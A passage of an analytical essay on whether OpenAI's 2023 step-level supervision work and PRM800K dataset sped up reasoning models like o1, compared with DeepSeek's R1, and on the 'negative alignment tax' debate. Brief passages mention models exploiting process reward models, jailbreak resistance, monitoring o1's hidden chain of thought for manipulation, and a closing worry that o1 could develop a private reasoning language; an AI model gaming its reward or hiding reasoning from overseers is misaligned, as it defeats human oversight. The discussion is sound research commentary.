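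The net effect of a one-day speed-up ranges from losing a full day to the equivalent of gaining most of a day. The value of a later day is just as uncertain. Christiano thought it could be much more than double that of a present day, especially for policy, since governments respond to what AI can already do. If a later day is worth four present days, a later delay of only a quarter of a day makes up for the speed-up, but if the two are worth the same, even a delay of 0.9 days isn't enough.

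Christiano pointed out that the argument can't apply to all progress at once. If every kind of AI research moved forward by a day, AGI would arrive a day sooner and nothing would be given back. He expected the amount given back to be positive in areas with little investment, which can expand quickly later, and negative in areas that already had a lot of it. He still advised strongly against speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. Capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so safety researchers had more useful work to do.

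Apart from his argument about overhangs, Christiano favored agents because he thought it was safer to build AI out of steps people understand than to train ever larger systems as a whole. Habryka doubted that developers would continue to build agents that way.

Extending the calculation to step-level supervision is speculative, but it shows that the effect of publishing depends on whether and when others would have found the same result or a substitute. Suppose step labels give AI progress a one-time boost of ten days, and OpenAI publishes them in 2023. Suppose also that without the paper, someone would have collected similar labels in 2025, when there was more money for reasoning research. The field would then have caught up in 2025, and AGI would arrive on the same date in both cases, but publishing would have given researchers slightly stronger models to study in the meantime. If nobody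 else would ever have found the result or a substitute, publishing would make AGI arrive ten days sooner.

The overhang argument favors publishing results that others would soon have found, but counts against publishing results that nobody else would have found. This changes the first half of the dilemma put to Christiano, because making an inevitable discovery early can be beneficial rather than neutral. The argument holds only if safety researchers make good use of the extra time with stronger models.

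### Would it have happened anyway?

A commenter on Christiano's July argument thought the first question, ahead of overhangs and the safety of agents, should be whether others would soon do the same thing anyway. The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, an agent that someone had built from a language model and told to destroy humanity. If people were going to build such an agent soon anyway, the commenter thought it was clearly better for evaluators to try it first, carefully and in a controlled setting. Building a better version than anyone else would have tried, or building it much sooner, was probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that people often can't know in advance which of these they are doing. Laboratories can also talk themselves into something reckless if each assumes that the others will do it.

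Christiano's evidence suggested that good ideas rarely depend on one group. Several people had independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. The idea spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method didn't yet work very well. On this view, better models matter more than any particular paper because they make old ideas work.

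Several groups were interested in step-level supervision, so someone would probably have found the accuracy gain before long. Ought was promoting the method in April 2022, DeepMind published its experiment that November, and OpenAI was collecting labels by January 2023. A free dataset was less certain, since another company might have kept such expensive labels to itself.

Christiano's main case for openness was about a different kind of information, what AI systems can and can't do. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing it were 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress. People who build language models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published tests mostly inform outsiders, such as governments. Developers who underestimate their own systems may also take too few precautions. Leake held nearly the opposite view, that news of AI's power does more harm by encouraging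 people to build it than good by frightening them, because one sufficiently capable builder is enough to kill everyone.

A reader who agreed with Christiano thought it was good to share test results but bad to share techniques for training the base model. Ways of prompting a model, organizing its work or training it further were also fine to share, if they drew out more ability without adding more opaque reasoning inside the model. OpenAI's paper seems mostly acceptable by this standard. Its test results showed outsiders how capable AI had become, and developers add a reward model trained on step labels after they have trained the base model. Publishing the score alone, without the labels, would have satisfied Christiano's argument about informing the public, but it would have done little for the alignment researchers OpenAI hoped to help.

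## November 2023 to January 2025: what reasoning models owed to step-level supervision

How much OpenAI's step-grading experiment sped up AI depends largely on what it contributed to reasoning models. OpenAI has disclosed little about that, so outsiders rely on leaks from November 2023, a few statements about o1 from September 2024, and a much fuller account from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a rival reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

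### The Q* reports

On November 22, 2023, a few days after OpenAI fired and rehired Sam Altman, Reuters and The Information reported that the company had made a breakthrough called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). According to *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023), Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, who described a letter in which several OpenAI researchers had warned the board that a discovery could threaten humanity. One source told Reuters that the new system could solve certain math problems given vast computing resources. It performed only at the level of grade-school students, but OpenAI's researchers were very optimistic about it.

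This was thin evidence, since Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* pointed out that no later reporting had tied Altman's firing to Q*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told staff what the stories were about without commenting on their accuracy.

Lambert (2023), in *The Q\* hypothesis*, noted that Reuters had revealed only a name and some high-level results. The results weren't impressive by themselves, because six months earlier OpenAI had published strong results on high-school competition problems, which are much harder than the grade-school problems Q\* reportedly solved. If Q\* was a breakthrough, it was presumably in the method, such as a way to do without human graders.

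Commentators tried to infer the method from public clues, starting with the name Q*. In reinforcement learning, a Q function estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and Q* usually denotes the optimal Q function. A* is a search algorithm that explores the most promising partial paths first. Both involve scoring an unfinished solution, which a process reward model (PRM) can do.

Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, guessed that OpenAI was having a model propose several next steps, then several more after each of those, while a PRM scored the branches. OpenAI would then train the model on the scored paths. The vast computing resources would have gone into having AI rather than people label the steps. For six months, Lambert had heard RLHF researchers talk about PRMs off the record, but he cited nobody who connected them to Q*. He added that the method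 would be a fun experiment even if it wasn't Q*.

Understanding AI made a similar guess, also without inside sources. OpenAI's generator and reward model resembled AlphaGo's two networks, one of which proposes moves while the other judges positions. OpenAI had also hired Noam Brown, who had built a superhuman poker AI and wanted to make such methods general. But a model can't practice on its own at scale unless something checks its work automatically, and in May OpenAI was still paying people to check steps.

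One of Understanding AI's examples suggests another reason for doubt. GPT-4 had to seat fifteen wedding guests at five tables and keep certain people apart. It filled three tables, but three of the remaining guests refused to sit with one another and only two tables were left. It also broke a rule by seating Grant with Ingrid. Replacing Ingrid with Kimmie would have fixed that table, but the same three guests would still have had too few tables. A PRM trained to spot mistakes might then approve all three filled tables, because each would follow the rules. A search algorithm needs an estimate of whether the plan can still succeed, which the labels in PRM800K, OpenAI's public dataset, don't directly measure.

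By the summer of 2024, commentators such as The Algorithmic Bridge were writing that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, which was o1's code name. According to Digital Trends, Reuters likened Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, a 2022 Stanford method that uses outcome supervision. In STaR, a model writes solutions, developers keep the ones that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those. Within a year, people had used rumors about what seems to have been the same project to support both process and outcome supervision.

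### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems on that year's AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, with one attempt per problem. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 1.8. On MATH, the problem collection used in the 2023 experiment, o1 scored 94.8% with one attempt per problem. In 2023, GPT-4 had needed 1,860 attempts per problem and a PRM to reach 78.2%.

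OpenAI said that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that the training was highly data-efficient. It didn't say whether it had rewarded final answers, individual steps or both. "Data-efficient" could hint at step labels, since their main advantage in 2023 was that models learned more from less data, but it could also describe many other methods. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said that OpenAI had published little explicit information about how the training worked.

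OpenAI disclosed one method that closely resembles the 2023 work. It sampled many solutions from o1 and used a "learned scoring function" to choose among them, which is best-of-N selection.

| How OpenAI chose o1's answer | AIME problems solved, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 11.1 |
| Majority vote among 64 attempts | 12.5 |
| Learned scoring function, 1,000 attempts | 13.9 |

The description of the scoring function fits either a PRM or an outcome reward model (ORM). Even if it was a PRM, it added at most 1.4 problems over voting, and some of that gain may have come from the extra attempts. The jump from 1.8 to 11.1 problems happened without it. A scoring function also helped in programming. A version of o1 with extra training scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when it chose its submissions using test programs and a scoring function, compared with 156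 when submissions were chosen at random.

OpenAI released more than a million step labels in May 2023 but was much less open about o1. It hid the model's raw chains of thought from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Brown, by then one of o1's researchers, compared the decision to keeping a model's weights private.

### The team behind o1

Many of the people OpenAI listed as having worked on o1 had also worked on the step-grading experiment by Lightman and colleagues, or were thanked in their paper for helping with it.

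| Role on OpenAI's o1 list | Authors of the 2023 paper | People thanked in it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational contributor | Lightman, Kosaraju, Cobbe, Sutskever | Gordon, Parascandolo, Selsam, Song |
| Leadership | none | Chen, Kaiser, Zaremba |
| Other research contributor | Baker | Murk, Sokolowsky, Ward |
| Safety evaluation only | none | Uesato |
| Not listed | Burda, Edwards, Lee, Jan Leike, Schulman | Achiam, Hendrycks, Hoeschele, Kostantinidis |

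Eight of o1's 21 foundational contributors appear in this table, including three of the 2023 paper's four primary authors. Jonathan Uesato, who led DeepMind's 2022 comparison, helped test o1 for dangerous capabilities.

This is good evidence that the same group did both projects, but weaker evidence that they used the same method, because a company's mathematics specialists would probably work on its next mathematics model whatever technique it used. The group also predates the step labels. In 2021, OpenAI published a paper on training verifiers, reward models that learned from final answers. Six of its first ten authors are on the o1 list, including Cobbe, Kosaraju and Jerry Tworek, who led o1 overall. By this measure, o1 is as strongly connected to a paper about outcome supervision as to the one about step-level supervision.

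After o1's release, Lightman described the path to it in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and the team had built "various different bespoke systems" to do so. After a number of fixes, a model trained with the method that led to o1 scored higher on mathematics tests than any of those systems. Lightman also noticed that when the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back to look for a better path, which the team called backtracking.

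Brown remembered long discussions about how to make a model backtrack or notice its own mistakes. The researchers eventually tried simply letting the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and these abilities emerged almost by themselves.

The 2023 setup was probably one of the bespoke systems, since it needed a separate reward model, expensive labels and hundreds of samples per problem. If so, the new method overtook step-level supervision. But Lightman didn't name the systems or explain the new method, and the hosts acknowledged that the team was limited in what it could say publicly. His account doesn't rule out that the new method also rewarded individual steps.

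Backtracking is another reason to doubt that OpenAI reused its 2023 reward model unchanged. Suppose a model solving x² + 3 = 7 confuses squaring with doubling, then notices the mistake and corrects it. The PRM multiplies the scores of all the steps, so if it gives the wrong step 0.04, the whole solution can't score above 0.04, however good the correction is. Training a model to raise that score would teach it to avoid visible mistakes but do little to teach it to fix them. To encourage backtracking, o1's most distinctive behavior, OpenAI would have had to change how it labeled or scored the steps.

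### DeepSeek's test of the alternative

DeepSeek's work offers the best evidence about whether step labels were necessary. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, from a large pretrained language model by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Instead of a reward model, DeepSeek used a program that compared mathematical answers with the answer key and ran tests on computer code.

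For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared them with one another. If attempt *i* earned reward rᵢ, its advantage was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, the others earn 0, and all follow the format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

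Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, even in a wrong step of a solution that reaches the right answer by luck. The method can still teach good reasoning with enough attempts, because sound steps lead to right answers more often. R1-Zero made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total, while people had labeled about 75,000 solutions for PRM800K. This difference in scale fits Lightman's suggestion in 2023 that the benefit of step labels might shrink with far more data.

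R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Partway through one algebra problem, it wrote "Wait, wait" and began reconsidering its steps, much like the backtracking Lightman had waited to see.

However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. This partly supports Lightman's warning in July 2023 that end-to-end training often produces reasoning people can't interpret. To make the second model, R1, more readable, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. At that stage it scored only 59.0% on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples. Further training brought the finished R1 to 79.8%, about the same as o1. DeepSeek also rewarded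 the model for staying in one language, which made it slightly less accurate.

R1 therefore did depend on some human guidance, but not on step grades. In a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from a model may be unreliable, and human labeling doesn't scale.
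- A model trained against a PRM will learn to exploit it. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek's team agreed that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions, which is what OpenAI had measured in 2023. But they found the benefit small compared with the extra computation PRMs required during large-scale reinforcement learning. They also tried tree search and couldn't get a model to keep improving that way. DeepSeek had tested both main parts of Lambert's guess about Q* and used neither to train R1.

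The team didn't publish measurements from its PRM experiments, and cautioned that its failures didn't mean the approach couldn't work. One possible problem is how it assigned credit. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, the process version of the algorithm credited each part of a solution with the sum of the rewards for the steps that followed. Summing can favor long solutions that contain a mistake. Five steps that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 add up to 3.7, while three sound steps at 0.9 add up to 2.7. *Stop Summation*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that training with summed rewards collapsed almost immediately. When the researchers used the lowest future reward instead, training with a PRM worked about as well as training with answer checks, and combining the two worked best. DeepSeek may have rejected a method it could have repaired, though it isn't clear that it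 used the same formula for R1.

The success of R1 made process rewards less popular, according to *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025). Some researchers kept working on them. In one set of tests in *GRPO-VPS* (2026), a new form of process supervision averaged 43.6%, rewarding outcomes alone averaged 41.0%, and another process-based method scored 39.1%.

### What R1 can and can't show

By January 2025, DeepSeek had built R1, a model about as good as o1, without rewarding individual steps. R1's pretrained model may have already learned from o1's reasoning, since text from o1 could have been on the internet when DeepSeek collected its data. To test whether the method depended on this, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small open model released a month before o1. Its AIME score rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of the model and 9.3%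 for GPT-4o. So the method works on a model that wasn't trained on o1's output, though this result is far below R1's. Step labels could still have had some influence, because PRM800K had been public for over a year and could have been in the training data of either base model.

R1 also came from a strong base model. In early experiments with smaller models, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Outcome-based reinforcement learning might have worked much less well on the models OpenAI had in 2022, and step labels could have been more useful then.

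By the time DeepSeek released R1, it knew from OpenAI's announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning on a chain of thought worked, and that performance kept improving with more training. OpenAI had to discover this itself. Brown said the company's leaders had kept investing despite early setbacks, and that much of the research hadn't panned out. Step-level supervision could therefore have helped OpenAI make the discovery even if DeepSeek didn't need it to repeat the result.

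### Four accounts of what step labels contributed

OpenAI may have used step labels directly to train o1, by rewarding individual steps or by having a PRM choose solutions for the model to learn from. The company had the labels, the reward model and most of the researchers it needed, and Lightman and colleagues had called reinforcement learning a natural next step. The scoring function that OpenAI used with o1 is the most likely descendant of the 2023 PRM. But in the podcast, neither Lightman nor Brown credited step labels for the breakthrough, and both said the abilities that most excited them emerged from a simpler method.

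The team could also have learned from step-level supervision and then dropped it. DeepSeek seems to have done this. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a paper on labeling steps automatically, had nine authors, and six of them, judging by names and initials, later worked on R1. The algorithm that trained R1 came from *DeepSeekMath*, which presented outcome and process versions of it and suggested that outcome rewards alone might not be enough for complex mathematics. A year later, DeepSeek used only outcome rewards for reasoning. OpenAI's researchers may have changed their minds in a similar way.

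The lesson is harder to identify. It may have been that GPT-4 could already solve problems it usually got wrong. In the team's cherry-picked example from 2023, only one solution in a thousand was correct, and the PRM ranked it first. Reinforcement learning depends on such rare successes because it can only make a model do more often what it already does sometimes. But the 2021 verifiers, trained on final-answer labels, had already shown much the same thing.

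In the third account, the credit goes to the team and its infrastructure. This account has the best documentary support because many of the same people worked on o1. Two of o1's foundational contributors, Giambattista Parascandolo and Daniel Selsam, had helped assemble MathMix, the mathematical training text for the 2023 experiment. MathGen, the team behind that experiment, still existed when OpenAI trained a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a team member told Scientific American.

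But most of that credit belongs to OpenAI's mathematics research in general. Several important members had been working together since at least 2021, and some of the infrastructure came from elsewhere. In *Jakub and Szymon*, Altman praised Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, two of o1's leaders, for scaling up reinforcement learning for a video game years earlier and for building much of the infrastructure behind OpenAI's discoveries. If the 2023 team had spent its labeling budget on a different mathematics project, OpenAI would still have had an experienced group ready to work on o1.

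The remaining possibility is that step labels were incidental and o1 would have turned out much the same without them. R1, the comparison with STaR, and Lightman's remark about the bespoke systems all support this. But R1 can only show that step labels were unnecessary in 2025, not that OpenAI did without them.

The evidence best fits a combination of the second and third accounts: a team that wanted better mathematical reasoning tried step labels, gained experience and useful tools, and then found a method that worked better. OpenAI may still have used step-level supervision directly, especially in the scoring function, and could settle the matter by describing how it rewarded o1.

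### Internal use and publication

OpenAI could have built a scoring function from final answers instead of step labels, as it did in 2021. That year, it had one language model write 100 solutions to each grade-school problem and a verifier pick the best, and a small pair of models did about as well as a single model 30 times larger. By 2023, using an outcome reward model instead of a process reward model would have lowered OpenAI's score on its main test by 5.8 percentage points. That loss is noticeable, but it would not have stopped the company from working on reasoning.

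The invented calculation in the last section put the speed-up from step labels at about a day and a half, assuming that other work would have supplied half of their contribution anyway. R1 is a reason to raise that share, and at nine-tenths the speed-up falls to about seven hours. Someone who thinks OpenAI found the outcome-based method only because of its work on step labels should raise the estimate instead, and could reasonably estimate that o1 itself would have come months later without that work. Public evidence doesn't rule this out, since nobody outside the company knows how the researchers arrived at their method.

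The effect of publication is easier to assess, because DeepSeek explained what it did. OpenAI's free labels saved outsiders from hiring graders, but *Math-Shepherd* offered an alternative in December 2023, about seven months after OpenAI's paper. Its method has a model continue from a step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step is probably a good one. This requires only an answer key, and the scores are better suited to search, because a correct step that leads to a dead end gets a low score.

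Training on these automatic labels raised the MATH score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Also using the reward model to choose among Mistral-7B's solutions raised the score to 43.5%. So even in this favorable case, step grades helped more with choosing solutions than with training the model that wrote them.

PRM800K therefore gave outsiders a lead of roughly seven months in obtaining step labels, or less if they could have paid for their own. The lead might have been longer if nobody would have thought of automatic labeling without OpenAI's example, but DeepMind had already described the benefits and costs of step labels in 2022. DeepSeek later dropped the method that outsiders got early. OpenAI's paper and the speculation about Q* may even have slowed DeepSeek down by encouraging it to spend time on reward models and tree search. This is a guess, since DeepSeek might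 have tried both anyway and may have learned from the failures.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" did supply one of the tests used to evaluate R1. DeepSeek measured R1's progress partly on the 500 problems that OpenAI had set aside in 2023, and R1 solved 97.3% of them. A shared test makes it easier to see which methods work, but DeepSeek relied mainly on the AIME and could have chosen other problems.

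Other publications probably did much more to spread reasoning models. In the comments on a forum post, *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, one person objected to people filling in the gaps from leaks, in case a future leak really mattered. Another replied that knowing some form of search or self-play works is little help to competitors, who already expect that and lack the details. DeepSeek published the details for o1-style reasoning, along with its models' weights. It also trained smaller models on 800,000 examples produced with R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, against 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly by reinforcement learning. Anyone could download these models and build on them without collecting step labels.

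## Late 2024: how both sides judged the episode after o1

In the months after o1's release, some alignment researchers cited it as proof that safety methods can also make models perform better, and others thought it had made AI harder to oversee. They disagreed partly because the optimists assumed that OpenAI had rewarded each step of o1's reasoning during training, while the critics assumed that it had rewarded final answers.

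### A safety method that competitors would have to adopt

The optimistic case came from AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment. In September 2024 its researchers posted *The case for a negative alignment tax* on LessWrong. The forum's reference page gave "No Tax" as the best case, in which making an AI system safe requires no sacrifice. AE Studio's team thought a negative tax, in which a method makes AI both safer and more capable, would be better still. Companies stand to make enormous sums from more capable AI, so the team considered it unrealistic to expect them to stop developing it. They argued that a method with a negative tax would spread even among companies that don't care about safety, because they would fall behind without it.

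The team's main example was RLHF, which every leading laboratory had adopted, probably for its effect on performance. They also quoted a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that training models to be helpful and harmless made small models less capable but large ones more capable. They accepted that RLHF was far from perfect and probably wouldn't work on much stronger systems, and they warned against advancing capabilities before reliable methods of this kind existed.

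Ought had made a gentler version of this argument in 2022, hoping that impressive results would persuade researchers to supervise process. AE Studio's team relied on competition instead. The evidence therefore matters more, because competition will spread a method that improves performance whether or not it also improves safety.

### What o1 could show

The team called o1 the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step, instead of only the outcome, improves both capabilities and alignment. They cited a fourfold improvement on StrongREJECT, a test of how well a model resists jailbreaks, or prompts designed to trick it into giving harmful answers. They added that earlier work had found the same in narrower settings.

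But OpenAI hadn't said that it rewarded o1's individual reasoning steps. One reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that the public documentation "neither confirms nor denies" this. Four months later, DeepSeek matched o1 without rewarding individual steps.

OpenAI had also said that it could not train o1's hidden chain of thought to follow company policy or please users, because it wanted to monitor that chain of thought for signs of manipulation. Some forum readers thought this counted against process supervision. One guessed that OpenAI had graded the steps for usefulness but not for safety. If so, step rewards made o1 more capable, and its resistance to jailbreaks came from something else.

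The StrongREJECT score can't isolate the effect of step rewards, because o1 differed in several ways from GPT-4o, the model OpenAI compared it with. It had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, it reasoned for longer before answering, and OpenAI had taught it safety rules and how to apply them. Measuring the effect of step rewards would require comparing two models that differ only in those rewards.

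### Does a safety score just track capability?

Two months before o1, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had offered a way to check whether a safety test measures anything besides general capability. The idea came from Dan Hendrycks, who had proposed with Mazeika in 2022 that researchers report both safety and capability gains. The team combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. That mix accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores.

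They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. With no ties among *n* models, the formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

A result of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five models:

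| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test X | Rank on safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The squared differences add up to 4 for test X, which gives a correlation of 0.8, and to 26 for test Y, which gives −0.3. A company could probably raise its score on test X by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". To raise its score on test Y, the company would need to do something other than make its model more capable.

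The team counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
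| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Researchers had used QuALITY and GPQA in experiments on scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues complained that "scalable oversight" had increasingly come to mean process-based feedback and better mathematics scores, not work on specific safety problems. They cited *Math-Shepherd*, the paper on automatic step labels, rather than OpenAI's 2023 paper. But OpenAI's measure of success, MATH, would clearly fail their test because it was one of the 12 benchmarks they used to define capability.

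DeepMind's count of faulty reasoning behind correct answers is a more promising measure of safety. The 2022 results include both final-answer error and reasoning error for ten combinations of training and selection. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.82, so combinations with fewer wrong answers also tended to have fewer reasoning errors. This is only a rough check, since all ten started from the same base model and several shared a reward model.

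Despite that high correlation, the models trained only on final answers had higher reasoning error than those trained only on human solutions, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. A safety measure can therefore track capability across many systems and still differ between two equally capable ones.

Ren and colleagues considered a similar defense, that researchers can agree to hold the model constant when they compare safety methods. They answered that such agreements had been weak in the past, because once a test becomes popular, developers raise their scores however they can. This is a good reason not to judge companies by such scores, but a controlled experiment can still be informative. OpenAI's small-scale comparison in 2023 held the solutions constant and changed only the labels, though it still measured success by correct answers.

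The correlation for GPQA also provides little evidence about oversight experiments that use its questions. Those experiments can measure how close non-experts get to the truth with a model's help. A stronger model may answer more of the questions on its own without making it any easier for non-experts to reach the truth.

By the standard of *Safetywashing*, AE Studio's team had chosen better evidence than OpenAI had in 2023. *Safetywashing* found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, so o1's large improvement probably didn't come from general capability alone. But the paper used different jailbreak tests and didn't include reasoning models. The improvement also still can't be attributed to step rewards.

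### Three meanings of "alignment tax"

Several readers objected to the term "negative tax" more than to the evidence. One argued that the term doesn't fit a technique people can use for either purpose. Their example was an agent that thinks through the consequences of each action before taking it, which lets it check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent completes 60% of its tasks without checking anything. Checking whether actions will work adds two seconds per action and raises the figure to 70%. An ethics check adds another second and leaves the figure at 70%. The tax looks negative when the ethical agent is compared with one that checks nothing. But a company that cares only about results would keep only the first check, and its agent would be faster than the ethical one. The reader made a similar point about RLHF,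 doubting that a model would become less capable if its trainers asked only for helpful answers and ignored harmlessness.

AE Studio's team accepted this for techniques that developers can set up either way. But they thought that improving capabilities is essential to how other techniques, such as RLHF, improve alignment, so a company can't get one benefit without the other.

Step-level supervision, at least as OpenAI used it, seems to have no separate safety component that a competitor could remove, because a company interested only in mathematics would have given the labelers much the same instructions. But any safety benefit then has to come from grading steps for correctness, and LessWrong readers had doubted in 2023 that this did much for safety.

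Another reader thought cost-effectiveness mattered more than performance. If a laboratory knows a cheaper way to improve its models, money spent on an alignment method is a positive tax even if that method also improves them. The team replied that some alignment methods might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. In 2023, someone could have argued this for step labels in mathematics, but that became much harder after DeepSeek got better results from automatic answer checks.

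The most useful reply separated three things that people call an alignment tax. They involve transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did:

1. **The gap between the nearest systems:** how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one.
2. **The gap between likely systems:** how much harder the transformative AI that people are likely to build would be if it had to be safe, compared with the average over safe and dangerous ones.
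3. **The average cost of alignment work:** how much effort spent on alignment takes away from the capability or usefulness of AI.

The reader pointed out that the third can be negative while the other two are positive. The following invented numbers measure difficulty in years of work and assume an 80% chance that the AI people build will be dangerous.

| | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
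| Nearest dangerous AI | 10 years | 8 years |
| Nearest safe AI | 16 years | 13 years |
| **Tax in the first sense** | **6 years** | **5 years** |
| Likely AI, if dangerous | 12 years | 10 years |
| Likely AI, if safe | 18 years | 15 years |
| Average over both | 13.2 years | 11 years |
| **Tax in the second sense** | **4.8 years** | **4 years** |
| Tasks a current model completes | 70% | 75% |
| **Tax in the third sense** | | **−5 percentage points** |

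This method improves current models and shortens the time to safe AI by more than the time to dangerous AI. But dangerous AI is still easier to build, and people could now build it two years sooner. The method helps if governments can hold dangerous AI back, because they would need to do so for five years instead of six. If they can't, alignment researchers have lost two years, the kind of loss that worried Soares in 2022.

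AE Studio's team agreed that a negative tax in the third sense doesn't make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. They said they weren't celebrating every capability gain from alignment research, but hoped for methods so powerful that anyone who wanted the most capable AI would have to use them. In the table, such methods would bring the nearest safe AI below eight years. R1 showed that step-level supervision didn't meet this standard.

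One reader rejected the team's best example, RLHF, arguing that it hides alignment failures by training models to avoid actions that people can recognize as bad. That would make its alignment tax hugely positive. The reader wanted people to judge RLHF by its effects on society, and noted that it can train an AI to remove spambots but can more easily train the spambots. The team answered that without such training, current models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or bombs. The argument was about RLHF, but a model trained on step grades could likewise learn to avoid only the mistakes its graders notice.

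### What alignment researchers thought about capabilities

AE Studio's interest in the subject came partly from its own survey. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, published results from about 125 alignment researchers in May, four months before o1. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two of the statements were about capabilities:

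| Statement | Somewhat or strongly disagreed |
|---|---|
| "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done" | About 70% |
| "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals" | About 65% |

Few respondents took the strictest position, but both statements are extreme. Almost any research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities. Neither statement is about publication, and someone who thought OpenAI should have kept its step labels private could easily disagree with both.

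More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so they did not simply favor faster progress. AE Studio suggested in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that researchers see capabilities work moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to add much to it. Others had made this counterfactual argument about RLHF and agents. But answers to the two statements don't show respondents' reasons, and some may have thought, as Christiano did, that the harm was real but worth accepting.

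They also overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work. If researchers hold back results for fear of disapproval, they may be following a norm that most of them don't support. The mostly negative replies to Leake's call for secrecy, also from May 2024, are consistent with this.

AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and a related forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Because the respondents volunteered, the margin of error for a random sample of this size, about eight percentage points, does not strictly apply. One forum reader suspected that they were more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researchers" suggests. The company replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR.

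### Was o1 a step backwards?

In *o1 is a bad idea*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that OpenAI had moved AI in the wrong direction. When someone asks an ordinary model like GPT-4 to reason step by step, it reads its own writing roughly as it reads anyone else's, so if the writing improves the answer, this is probably because of what the words mean. Demski argued that o1's training rewarded *anything* in the text that led to better answers. That could be better reasoning or phrasing that happens to push the network toward the right answer for reasons no reader would notice, so the model could in principle develop a private language.

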